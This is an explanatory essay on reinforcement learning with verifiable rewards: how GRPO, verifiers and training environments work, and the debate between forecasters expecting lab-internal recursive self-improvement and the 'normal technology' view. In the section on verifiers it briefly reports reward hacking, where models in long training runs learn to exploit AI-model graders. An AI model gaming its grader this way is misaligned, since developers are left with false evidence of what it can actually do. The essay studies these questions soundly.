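# Reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks as a source of AI capability without deployment

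## How models are trained on tasks a computer can check

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains AI models by trial and error: a model attempts tasks, a computer program grades the attempts, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. AI companies have relied on it heavily since 2024, at first for mathematics and code and later for simulated office work. This has made an old question more pressing, which is whether AI can become much more capable even if few people use it. Capability here means what a model can do when someone gives it a task and suitable tools. Deployment is the use of a model for real work by people or organisations; use by the developer's own staff is called internal use. Diffusion is the spread of a technology through an economy as people and organisations adopt it and adapt to it, which took decades for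 electricity. Some forecasters expect capability to run far ahead of deployment and diffusion, because a model can practise gradeable tasks inside the lab day and night. Others, who regard AI as a "normal technology", argue that most consequential work can't easily be checked automatically, and that competence at it comes only from field feedback, which is information about success or failure that only real use or real experiments can supply.

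The method needs verifiable tasks, meaning tasks whose results a program, called the verifier, can grade quickly, cheaply and without human judgment. Examples include doing a sum and fixing a bug in software that has decent tests. An open-ended task, such as writing a merger plan or a history lecture, has no agreed automatic grade, and part of the work is deciding what a good result would be.

### One round of training

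Training starts from a pretrained model, which has learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. The model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities, so asking the same question twice can produce two different answers. On a hard mathematics problem, most of the answers will be wrong, but a few may be right, and the method depends on those correct answers.

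*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes one round of this training. The software picks 32 questions and has the model write 16 attempts at each, 512 in all. Each attempt consists of reasoning followed by a final answer. On a mathematics question, the verifier gives a 1 to each attempt whose answer matches the reference answer and a 0 to the others. An update then slightly changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the tokens in the better attempts become more probable and those in the worse ones less so. The updated model gets the next 32 questions. DeepSeek ran 10,400 rounds for its first model of this kind, or about 5.3 million attempts.

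How much better is "better"? DeepSeek's algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), answers by comparing each attempt with the others at the same question. If r is an attempt's score, its advantage A is

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

where the mean and the standard deviation run over all the attempts at that question. Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two are correct. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct attempt therefore gets 0.75 / 0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433, about −0.58. The update pushes hard towards the two successes and gently away from the six failures, and the pushes cancel in total. A rarer success counts for more: had only one of the eight been correct, its advantage would have been +2.65.

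If all eight attempts are correct, or all eight are wrong, every score equals the mean and every numerator is zero. The model learns nothing from these attempts, though they take as much computing time as any others. The standard deviation is also zero, so programmers typically add a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero.

In an article for the research organisation Epoch AI, Barber and Denain collected the views of 18 people at AI developers and at the startups that sell them tasks. Several wanted the model to succeed at a new task at least 2 or 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. When success is this rare, more attempts make it likelier that the model succeeds at least once. At a success rate of 2%, a group of 16 attempts contains a success only about 28% of the time, while a group of 64 does so about 73% of the time. One interviewee suggested dropping a task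 once the model solves it about 70% of the time. A task's value for training therefore depends on the model's current ability, and a task that is too hard now can become suitable after a few thousand more training steps.

The formula gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so a pointless detour in a correct solution is reinforced as much as the step that solved the problem. Only averaging over a great many attempts separates the two. Dividing by the standard deviation also gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all the attempts agree, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. Some researchers have proposed leaving the division out, but that plays down questions with a few successes among many failures, which are arguably the ones that teach the most. A rough measure of a question's weight is the sum of the absolute values of its eight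 advantages. By this measure, a question with one success in eight attempts has 66% of the weight of a question with four successes if the division is kept, and 44% if it is left out.

GRPO also limits how far a single update can move the probabilities, and it penalises the model for drifting from an earlier copy of itself. DeepSeek refreshed that copy every 400 steps.

The older alternative is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which trains a second network, the value model, to predict from an unfinished attempt how well the attempt will turn out. The value model is usually about as big as the main one, so it takes a lot of memory and compute. Prediction also gets harder as the reasoning gets longer, since the main model may retract late in an attempt what it wrote early on. When DeepSeek compared the algorithms on a small model, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at the usual default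 setting and nearly as well after careful tuning. This suggests that GRPO's main benefit is saving memory and compute rather than improving results, and some developers have since gone back to value models for reasons discussed below.

This training loop does not involve customers. It requires a pretrained model, a set of questions, computing time and a verifier, and a company can have all of these before it releases anything. The forecasters' argument rests on that fact, and how widely that argument applies depends on what a verifier can check.

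### What a verifier checks

Answer matching is the fastest kind of check, and grading takes almost no time. *DeepSeek-R1* describes 26,000 mathematics questions, each with a number, an expression or an equation as its answer, and 22,000 multiple-choice science questions. But the verifier checks only the final answer, so a lucky guess earns the same reward as a sound derivation, and a blind guess on a question with four options is right a quarter of the time. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to verify.

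Software tests allow more variety in the form of a solution but check its behaviour more strictly. The verifier runs the model's program on a set of inputs and checks the outputs, so any program that works will pass, including one that nobody had thought of. Their weakness is coverage, because they only sample what a program does. Good tests can also be hard to obtain. DeepSeek collected several thousand problems from two programming-contest sites that do not publish their test cases, and had an older model write programs to generate some. DeepSeek then discarded the test cases that known-correct submissions failed and kept those that exposed known-wrong ones. Even with excellent tests, a verifiable task can include an open-ended one that the tests do not measure. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions may pass the tests while some are better engineered, a difference the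 tests do not detect.

Proof checkers provide the strictest check. A mathematician or a model writes a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program checks every inference. Because the program checks the entire argument and not just its conclusion, a model cannot pass by guessing, and DeepSeek's reason for leaving proofs out does not apply here. Someone first has to state the problem correctly in the formal language, because the checker will also accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. Proof checkers are of little use outside mathematics and the parts of computing that people have formalised.

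Some developers use another AI model as the grader. *MintAct* (2026), which concerns agents that operate phone and desktop software, uses a language model to judge whether the agent has completed its task. This stretches the idea of a verifier, because the grade is an automated judgment. DeepSeek did not use model judges for reasoning tasks because it had observed that models in long training runs learn to exploit them. This is a case of reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing what the task was meant to require.

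In November 2025 Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and a co-founder of OpenAI, reduced the requirements to three conditions, which Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog. The environment has to be resettable, so that the model can start again from the same point; efficient, so that the model can make many attempts; and rewardable, meaning that an automatic process can score any attempt. A chess program satisfies all three. A drug trial has a good outcome measure but fails the other two conditions, because it takes years and can't be restarted with the same patients in their original condition.

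Karpathy went further, arguing that verifiability best predicts what AI will automate. He says neural networks automate tasks whose results someone can verify, whereas conventional software automates tasks a programmer can specify. He thinks this explains why progress is so "jagged", with models excelling at some tasks and doing poorly at similar ones. An O'Reilly article that quotes the argument welcomes the emphasis on verification but warns that it could prove harder than training the models. Tasks can meet all three conditions to varying degrees, and money and engineering can change how well they do so. Multi-step computer work is the clearest example.

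### Building environments for computer work

A model can answer a mathematics question from the text alone, but to fix a bug or file an expense report it needs files to open, buttons to press, and software that responds to its actions. A training environment provides these in a resettable software setting with a task and a verifier, so that the model can practise many times. Barber and Denain's examples include an imitation of Airbnb, in which the model has to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city for certain dates, and an imitation of Excel, in which it has to build a pivot table of revenue by region and the grader compares the result with a reference solution. One imitation spreadsheet can support hundreds of tasks, while a software repository more often supports just one.

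A simple environment is mostly a database. *Agent World Model* (2026) describes how to generate such environments automatically from a description of a scenario and a list of tasks that someone might want done there. A program creates a database, fills it with invented records that fit the tasks, and writes tools for reading and changing it, along with a check for each task. The model can access the database only through the tools. The environment is easy to reset by restoring the original records. *MintAct* describes a similar process, in which a coding agent writes both the environment and its tasks and keeps revising until the tasks are solvable.

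Software engineering tasks can be made from changes that programmers have already made to real projects. Reflection, an AI company that published its first open-weight model (one that anyone can download) in November 2026, explains how it does this in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). An AI agent takes the project as it stood before the change, works out how to install and run it, and writes a verifier. Reflection then checks that the old code fails the verifier and that the code with the programmers' change passes.

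That catches broken environments but not unfair ones, where the tests can require something the task description leaves out or accept a partial solution. One AI judge looks for reasonable solutions that the tests would wrongly reject, and where practical writes one and runs it. Another tries to write incomplete or incorrect solutions that the tests would wrongly accept. For larger tasks, an agent removes a substantial feature and its tests from a working program, and the task is to rebuild the feature. Tasks that involve typing commands into a terminal must pass a simpler check, in which the reference solution scores 1 on all five runs and a script that does nothing scores 0 on all five. Reflection began with several million candidate tasks from public collections, vendors and its own pipelines, and kept nearly one million.

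AI does most of the work here, and human experts check samples of the judges' decisions. But the mined tasks record work that people did on real projects, often because something had gone wrong for a user. This sort of environment relies heavily on past deployment, even though it needs no new deployment.

Developers can spend money to make more tasks meet Karpathy's conditions, and prices give some idea of how far this can go. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and AI industries, says that an imitation website costs about $20,000 and that OpenAI has bought hundreds of them to train and develop its ChatGPT agent. Developers buy each website once and can reuse it for future models. According to Barber and Denain, a faithful copy of a complicated product such as Slack, the workplace chat program, can cost about $300,000, and single tasks mostly sell for between $200 and $2,000.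 Mechanize, a startup that sells such tasks, estimates that a developer spends around $2,400 on computing for each task in training, so a bad task can easily waste more money on computing than it cost to buy. Bad tasks seem to be common. One researcher complained of many buggy imitation websites that teach nothing useful.

### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

The recent wave began with o1, a model that OpenAI announced on 12 September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) showed in two charts that the model's accuracy rose with the amount of reinforcement learning and with the time it spent reasoning before it answered. The test was the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a set of 15 problems for the strongest American high-school students. Every answer is a whole number, which makes answers easy to check by matching. GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier model, averaged 12% on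 the 2024 exams, and o1 averaged 74%. Both charts plotted computing power on a logarithmic scale, so each further gain of the same size required multiplying the computing power used. OpenAI published very little about how it trained the model.

Two months later, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" in *Tülu 3*, a project of the Allen Institute for AI. Reinforcement learning for chatbots usually used a reward model, trained on human preferences, to score each answer. Lambert and colleagues replaced the reward model with a function that returns 10 if the answer is verifiably correct and 0 if it is not. They did not present the idea as wholly new, since earlier researchers had done much the same for mathematics alone. They trained with PPO on roughly 30,000 prompts from two collections of mathematics problems and a set of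 instructions with constraints that a program can check.

The gains were modest. The version with 8 billion parameters (weights) improved from 84.3% to 87.6% on grade-school mathematics and from 42.0% to 43.7% on harder competition problems. The version with 70 billion stayed at 93.5% on the grade-school set, probably because it had little room to improve there. Lambert and colleagues also found that adding the old reward model's scores to the verifier's made the results noisier and worse, a finding that has held up since.

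In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1 and the experimental R1-Zero. R1-Zero is the more informative of the two because DeepSeek left out so much of the usual training process. Developers normally put a pretrained model through supervised fine-tuning, in which it imitates worked examples, before any reinforcement learning. DeepSeek skipped that stage, on the hypothesis that human ways of reasoning might limit what the model would try. It started directly from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek instructed the model only to reason first and then answer, putting each part between its own markers. The reward consisted entirely of two equally weighted rule-based checks, one of the answer and one of the format.

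The revised text of *DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, with a single attempt at each problem, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common answer among several attempts raised it to 86.7%. Both 77.9% and 86.7% are well above the human competitors' average.

Over the run, the model's attempts grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, though nobody had told it to write more. It began to recheck its own steps, and at one point its use of the word "wait" rose sharply. Some of the improvement clearly came from the extra room to work. When DeepSeek raised the limit on an attempt from 32,768 tokens to 65,536 at step 8,200, both accuracy and length jumped. Researchers still dispute whether this kind of training gives a model new abilities or mostly makes existing ones reliable.

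R1-Zero was poorly suited to being a product because it mixed English and Chinese in one chain of reasoning and was often hard to read. DeepSeek built R1 with several more training stages, including a few thousand readable examples at the start and, towards the end, reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, barely above R1-Zero, but did far better on tests of how well it followed instructions and pleased users. DeepSeek needed only reference answers and tests for the mathematics and code rewards, but trained the helpfulness reward model on public datasets and questions from users who had agreed to share their data.

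DeepSeek reported that it had done little reinforcement learning on software engineering because each attempt took so long to evaluate, and that R1 was therefore not much better at it than the company's previous model. In Karpathy's terms, the tasks were resettable and rewardable but not efficient.

### What has changed since

Much of the work since R1 has gone into that problem. The most detailed recent account comes from Reflection, whose Beam model is strong and open but not the best in the world; the companies with the best models publish less. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a run of more than 100 million attempts, about twenty times as many as R1-Zero made, over four weeks on 10,500 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The run used some 600 times as many chip-hours as the largest Tülu 3 run, which took 46 hours on 256 older chips. The tasks have changed as well. Most of R1's roughly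 80,000 reasoning questions required one answer, given once. Beam trained on software repairs, terminal sessions, web searches and professional office work alongside mathematics and science. Reflection says that scores across its tests were still rising when the run ended, with no sign of a plateau, though it was describing its own model and selected the tests itself.

On long tasks, generating attempts takes far more time than updating the model. *PEARL* (2026), a paper on training systems, found that generating attempts took 81.8% of the running time for a small model trained on software tasks, even with four times as many chips generating attempts as updating the model. Attempts also vary greatly in length, so a system that waits for the slowest one leaves chips idle. The common remedy is asynchronous training, in which one set of chips generates attempts continuously while another updates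 the model and periodically sends over the new weights.

The drawback is that the model has changed somewhat by the time it learns from an attempt. In Beam's run the lag averaged five versions. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), which covers another model trained this way, describes rules for handling this lag. The system uses an attempt only if recent versions of the model produced a large enough share of it, and it ignores the older part. It also discards attempts that failed because the environment crashed, since these would teach the model to avoid sensible actions.

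GRPO fits this arrangement badly because a group's mean can't be computed until its last attempt has finished. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead makes one attempt at a time and goes back to using a value model to judge it. In its experiments, training stayed stable for about a thousand steps and beat an improved form of GRPO. The value model, a part of PPO that DeepSeek had dropped to save money, turns out to be useful once the tasks are long enough. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) still uses GRPO to train separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics, coding and agent work, then trains a single model to reproduce what the specialists do. Reflection likewise trained separate models for agent work and for safety and merged them at the end.

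Demand for new environments has meanwhile shifted towards office work. The people Barber and Denain interviewed thought mathematics might be shrinking as a share of the market and expected most growth in coding and in business workflows, such as updating customer records or turning a brief into slides. They also wanted longer tasks that run from start to finish across several programs. Researchers use the term "time horizon" for the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. A model with a 50% time horizon of four hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person four hours, however long the model itself takes.

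## The forecasters' case: capability can grow inside the lab

Forecasters who expect capability to run far ahead of adoption rely, with differences of emphasis, on three premises:

1. Developers can produce verifiable tasks in quantity with computing power and paid labour.
2. The skills that models learn from those tasks include the ones that AI research needs.
3. AI companies use their own new models at once, without waiting for anyone else to adopt them.

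If all three are true, a company can train a model, use it to do the research for a better one, and repeat the process while most businesses are still working out how to use an old model. This loop is called recursive self-improvement.

The forecasters' case depends most on the premise about research skills. If that premise is false, developers could still train models that are superb at gradeable work, and their staff could still use those models as soon as training ends, but whatever the models do badly would soon slow research. Capability would still grow faster than adoption in mathematics and programming, but without the acceleration that makes the forecasts so dramatic. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, raised the same weak points in Rising Tide's *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, asking where beyond mathematics and coding a computer can grade answers to hard problems,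 and how much improvement in the graded areas will carry over to other work.

### Training and in-house use in *AI 2027*

The best-known account of such a loop is *AI 2027* (2025), a month-by-month scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They considered 2027 the most likely year for human-level AI, though their median estimates were somewhat later.

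The scenario follows OpenBrain, a fictional company focused on models that can speed up AI research. By January 2027 it is training a model called Agent-2 almost continuously on a growing collection of video games, coding challenges and research tasks, and updating the model's weights every day. OpenBrain also generates and filters large amounts of synthetic data, and spends billions of dollars paying people to record themselves solving long tasks.

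Agent-3, which follows in March, depends on a method called iterated distillation and amplification. In the amplification step, the company spends far more computing power than usual on each problem, by letting the model think longer or running many copies, and keeps the best results. In the distillation step, it trains a new model to reach those results directly, with less computing power. Then it repeats both steps with the new model. The method requires a way to judge which results are best, so early versions worked on mathematics and code, where answers are easy to check. By this point in the scenario, models can judge more subjective things, such as the quality of a piece of work, well enough for the method to spread to many other tasks. This is a large assumption, and the extension to open-ended tasks depends on it.

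Even so, research taste lags behind other skills in *AI 2027*. This is the ability to decide what to study next and which experiments to run, and it is hard to train because feedback takes longer and data is scarcer. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed, yet its algorithms improve only four times as fast as they would without AI. It then has its automated programmers build environments to teach taste. In these, a thousand copies work on research problems together using a few hundred chips, and they score higher for more impressive progress. By June, algorithms are improving ten times as fast as they would without AI. Better algorithms had supplied about half of all progress, and computing power still grows at its usual rate, so overall progress speeds up by roughly (10 + 1) / 2, or a little over five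 times.

Customers see little of this. OpenBrain uses its first research model, Agent-1, internally for some time and releases it only when competitors have matched its previous public model. It keeps Agent-2 to itself, partly because of the danger and partly because it would rather use the model for research. The public gets nothing better than Agent-1 from OpenBrain until July 2027, when the company releases a cheaper, weaker version of Agent-3.

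### Which adopters matter

Scott Alexander, a blogger and doctor who had rewritten *AI 2027* to make it more readable, defended this picture later in 2025 in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the main proponents of the "normal technology" view, had pointed out that hospitals and courts still mostly use decades-old statistical methods for important predictions. Alexander replied that the boldest adopters set the pace, and that people often don't wait for their institutions. He cited a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, at a time when hospitals still had no good AI tool for predicting sepsis.

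Alexander's more important argument is that the scenario needs only a few adopters: the AI labs, the government (especially politicians and their staff) and the military. The labs face little regulation and know better than anyone how to use AI, so not much stops them from using their latest models straight away. He grants that factories are harder, because someone may have to build robots and refit the buildings.

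Of these adopters, only the labs are relevant to whether capability can grow without deployment. Government and military use is deployment, and it matters to Alexander because it would let AI change the world before ordinary businesses had caught up. His evidence for government and military adoption is thinner. He cites a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI at least several times a week, and $800 million of Defense Department contracts with four AI companies. Both show that officials are keen to try AI, but not that they rely on it for decisions.

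Alexander's argument about the labs doesn't depend on how they train their models. For skills that seem to need years of experience in the world, he replies that future models may learn from much less data. He doesn't argue that developers will turn those skills into verifiable tasks.

### How much of AI research has a cheap check

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, makes this case explicitly in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, published in spring 2026 ("SWE" stands for software engineering). He argues that an easy check helps in two ways. During training, developers can reward the model for passing it. Later, on a real task, the model can write and run its own tests and fix whatever fails, so a mistake rarely ruins the result. Greenblatt thinks the second effect is very large. He sees a much bigger gap between tasks a model can check itself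 and tasks only its developers can check than between the latter and tasks that are hard for anyone to check.

He tried this kind of work on two software projects that he thought would take people 3 to 30 years of labour. The models completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work, though the code was low quality. As of March 2026, he put the 50% time horizon for easily checked software tasks that need no new ideas at between a month and several years. That was about 20 times the horizon on the tasks that METR, an independent evaluator, uses to measure time horizons; he had expected about four times. He thought the horizon for 90% reliability was much shorter. Results from MirrorCode, a benchmark of very long programming tasks from METR and Epoch AI, are consistent with these estimates. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 466* that models completed week-long tasks but could not solve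 the hardest ones.

Greenblatt himself says that not that much AI research can be checked cheaply. The work that can be includes writing a fast version of an experiment from a precise specification, building many internal tools, and trying out prompts against a good benchmark. Many changes to a full-scale training run can't be checked cheaply, because only an expensive experiment shows whether they worked. Much of the work of choosing experiments and interpreting the results can't be either, because it takes taste. Greenblatt thinks models have quite bad taste in many areas and that it is improving substantially more slowly than their general ability to carry out tasks.

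He also gave the models an AI research task whose results were easy to check, which was to improve something that people had already optimised well. The models made between a few days' and a little over a week's worth of progress. They spent most of their effort on small tweaks, and were poor at finding new ideas and choosing among them. This was a single, hard task, but it suggests that easy checking isn't enough when a problem needs ideas.

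Greenblatt, who makes the verifiable-task argument most explicitly, concludes that very high performance on easily checked tasks would, by itself, speed up AI research moderately until companies ran into some other bottleneck. He thinks the speedup could be larger if models also developed somewhat better research taste. Much of the field's current progress comes from fairly unimaginative research, so a very fast engineer with mediocre taste would help a great deal, and such models might resemble that engineer. He therefore raised his probability that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a little under 30%.

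Some of the success on long software projects may also come from how easily the work can be split up and delegated. A commenter on the Alignment Forum copy of *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* argued that this is the main reason models do well on the very longest tasks, and expected less impressive results on work that could not be divided among a huge team of people who each know little about the whole. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who works at METR, similarly suggests in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that most software projects that take many months of labour are bundles of tasks that take a few weeks each.

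If they are right, a year-long programming project is weaker evidence than it seems about a research problem that somebody has to hold in their head all at once. Cotra herself is fairly bullish. She thinks that once models can consistently do 80-hour tasks, a team of them might make steady progress on software projects of almost any size. She doubts that this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months.

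A small forecasting exercise shows how much depends on this premise. In *AI Takeoff*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ronbodkin (2026) adapts the AI Futures Project's recent model by splitting research taste into two skills: judging which small-scale results will hold up at full scale, which later experiments can check, and judging whether a better score means a better model, which is much harder to supervise. When both improve at the rate the AI Futures Project assumes, AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything arrives in June 2027. When the hard-to-supervise skill improves at a sixth of that rate, it arrives in February 2029. Nobody knows the true rate, so neither date deserves much trust, but changing this one assumption moves the forecast by 20 months. Even the later date is early by most people's standards.

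### Staff, contractors and customers

The forecasters' case requires that AI can improve without outside deployment, but not that it can improve without human feedback. *AI 2027* includes a lot of human feedback, from workers who record themselves solving tasks to researchers who supply research taste. In the scenario's June 2027, 250,000 copies of Agent-3 write code, but removing the human researchers would still halve the speed of research. Greenblatt's experiments also needed a person. He spent an hour or two writing guidance for the models, reminded them of their priorities, and thought 15 minutes of tips each day would be well worth the time.

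Internal use also provides some field feedback. An engineer at an AI company who relies on a model's code finds out when it breaks, just as a customer would. The company learns mostly about programming and AI research, and much less about nursing or tax law. So the fact that models still need human judgment is a weak objection to the forecasters' case if a company can hire people who have that judgment. Critics would have a stronger objection if they could identify knowledge that AI research needs and that no employee or contractor can supply.

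The supply of tasks also depends on people. In May 2025, Greenblatt wrote in Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* that a shortage of useful environments was holding back reinforcement learning. If people had to build most environments by hand, he expected their labour to become a bottleneck. If models or programs could generate them, training could keep growing more easily. Reflection's pipeline, in which AI does most of the work of turning old software changes into tasks, points towards the second case. But in 2026 Greenblatt was still unsure whether building environments counts as an easily checked task, because it is hard to tell whether an environment is good and unclear how much harm bad ones do.

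Customers also matter as a source of revenue. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain earns $35 billion in 2026, against computing costs of $40 billion. That revenue pays for much of the training, even where outside deployment does not improve the model, and investors would have to make up the difference if sales fell short. The three premises leave out this dependence on revenue.

### The forecasting record

The people who make this case have often been wrong, in both directions. At the start of 2025, Greenblatt thought that a large increase in reinforcement learning might produce very fast progress, perhaps a 50% time horizon of eight hours by that summer. In August he reported in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that this hadn't happened. Time horizons had doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 days over the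 longer run, but there had been no very large jump. He lowered his probability of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15%. Redwood Research's *Trust me bro just one more RL scale* similarly concludes that reinforcement learning probably put 2025 somewhat above the trend but didn't break it as large-scale deep learning had.

*AI 2027* also predicted somewhat faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (February 2026) estimated that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. They had expected a score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, and the best model got 74.5%. Respondents to a survey they cite also overestimated progress on this test, expecting 88% by the end of 2025, when the actual score was 81%. Revenue, however, exceeded predictions.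 OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than *AI 2027* had predicted, and the survey's respondents underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two. By July 2026, newer data had raised the overall estimate of the pace to about 75%.

In 2026, by contrast, the forecasts were mostly too low. In January, Cotra's median forecast was that the best model would have a time horizon of 24 hours on METR's software tasks by the end of the year. In February, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 already had a time horizon of about 12 hours. By March, Cotra guessed that the figure would be more than 100 hours by year's end. The February estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR was running out of hard tasks. It had only 19 that would take a person more than eight hours, and the model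 solved 14 of them at least some of the time.

The AI Futures Project made a similar correction in April. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. That date is when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The change came partly from new data on time horizons and partly from Kokotajlo's judgment, after seeing Opus 4.6, that an automated coder would need an 80% time horizon of only one year, not three as he had previously thought.

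That sort of judgment is hard to check, since nobody knows which time horizon, if any, would be enough. In their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) therefore added two other measures, revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. They preferred the second. If AI makes programmers 1.5 times as fast, the gain is 0.5. They estimated how often this gain doubles and when it will reach the level of an automated coder. Their forecast dates became only slightly earlier.

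The biggest revision came on 10 November 2026, after METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI accounted for a speed-up of about 1.7 times. Less than three months earlier, even in their most aggressive forecast, they had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

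The forecasters used several methods to estimate when the superhuman researcher will arrive. Extending the recent trend in research taste in a straight line gives July or September 2027. Extending staff members' own reports of how much AI speeds them up gives mid-2028. Running their existing model, and keeping only the simulated histories that match METR's estimate, gives February 2027. The methods share much of their evidence, and a lot of it comes from one company, so their agreement is weaker support than it would be if they were independent. The earliest date also comes from the model whose predictions had just proved so far off. A speed-up due to AI is good evidence that models have some of the skills AI research needs, but it doesn't show whether they learned those skills from verifiable tasks.

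In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that the dates should move closer but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thought many people were only now making changes they should have made months earlier, and worried that some were overreacting.

Lifland and colleagues' forecast is conditional on nobody deliberately slowing development by much. By the end of November, this condition was less certain to hold. According to news reports collected in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), Anthropic had delayed training its next model and imposed a 14-day waiting period on AI self-improvement, and OpenAI had joined its call for a slower pace without making specific commitments. A two-week wait would hardly affect the forecast dates, but the industry-wide pause that Lifland and colleagues want would affect them a great deal.

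## The normal-technology case: important work lacks cheap checks

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the main opposing view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, the same month that *AI 2027* appeared. They use "normal" broadly enough to include electricity and the internet, and they accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. But they expect the economic effects to take decades. They also think much of the most valuable knowledge comes from outside the lab, where a company can't get it faster by buying more chips.

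### From methods to applications to use

Narayanan and Kapoor divide progress into stages. Invention produces new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products and applications. In adoption, people decide to use the applications, and in diffusion, organisations, laws and habits slowly change around them. Each stage has its own limits on speed, so methods can improve quickly while the later stages lag. Electric dynamos, for example, did little for measured productivity until nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station. Factory owners gained much from electricity only when they redesigned whole factories around the production line, and they had to learn by experiment how to organise, hire and train people for the new layout.

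The gap between methods and applications is less familiar. Narayanan and Kapoor accept the "bitter lesson" of AI research, that general methods with more computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human expertise, but they deny that it carries over to products. Social media companies' recommender systems run on general machine-learning models, yet programmers still had to write about a million lines of code around those models. Narayanan and Kapoor do grant that more general methods often make applications easier to build, and that a large language model makes a translation app almost trivial to build.

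Their central contrast is between board games and self-driving cars. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, received only the rules of chess and shogi and then played itself millions of times. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaZero and MuZero*, it mastered chess in 9 hours and shogi in 12. Developers of self-driving cars have spent more than two decades working through a similar loop, in which better technology lets a car drive in more realistic conditions, the driving yields better data, and the data improve the technology. Unlike a lost game of chess, a crash can kill someone, so safety limited how much developers could expand the driving in each round. Public roads also fail Karpathy's first condition, because nobody can reset them after a crash.

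Most work is less dangerous than driving, but mistakes in booking travel or answering customers are still serious enough that a company can't let an agent learn by making them. Narayanan and Kapoor call the result a "capability-reliability gap". In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to a machine-learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) reported that across about two years of models from three leading companies, accuracy on two benchmarks rose sharply while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. An agent with 70% accuracy might succeed every time on the same 70% of tasks, in which case a company can safely give it those tasks. Or it might fail unpredictably 30% of the time on any task, which makes it close to useless for unsupervised work. Narayanan said that none of the agent benchmarks his team had looked at distinguished between these two cases.

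Even where mistakes do little harm, much of what an organisation knows is unwritten. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect developers to go through trial and correction separately in each sector, and for complex tasks perhaps in each organisation. Privacy concerns and data-sharing rules, in healthcare for instance, make it harder to pool the lessons.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to face harder limits where it has to go beyond what people already know. New scientific and social knowledge will probably require experiments on people and organisations, from drug tests to economic policies. These experiments place burdens on society, and Narayanan and Kapoor think societies probably won't, and shouldn't, let AI developers scale them up rapidly.

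### Two reasons why a check may be missing

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example of work that is hard to grade is law. Sorting legal requests by area of law is easy to evaluate because it has clear right answers. Preparing a legal filing takes judgment about strategy, on which good lawyers disagree. They think that automating the filings would change the profession far more than automating the sorting. They see the same pattern in other fields, where tasks that are easier to measure are less likely to resemble the complicated, contextual work that professionals are hired to do. This is plausible, but they support it with examples from law and software rather than a survey of occupations, so it is best read as a tendency with exceptions.

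The argument also combines two different obstacles. The first is that some work, such as a legal filing, has no agreed grade. A developer might get around this by training a model to judge filings as experienced lawyers do. The second is that some grades are good but take years to get, as in a drug trial. Training a model on doctors' judgment wouldn't remove this delay, because even experienced doctors don't know whether a new drug works until it has been tested on patients.

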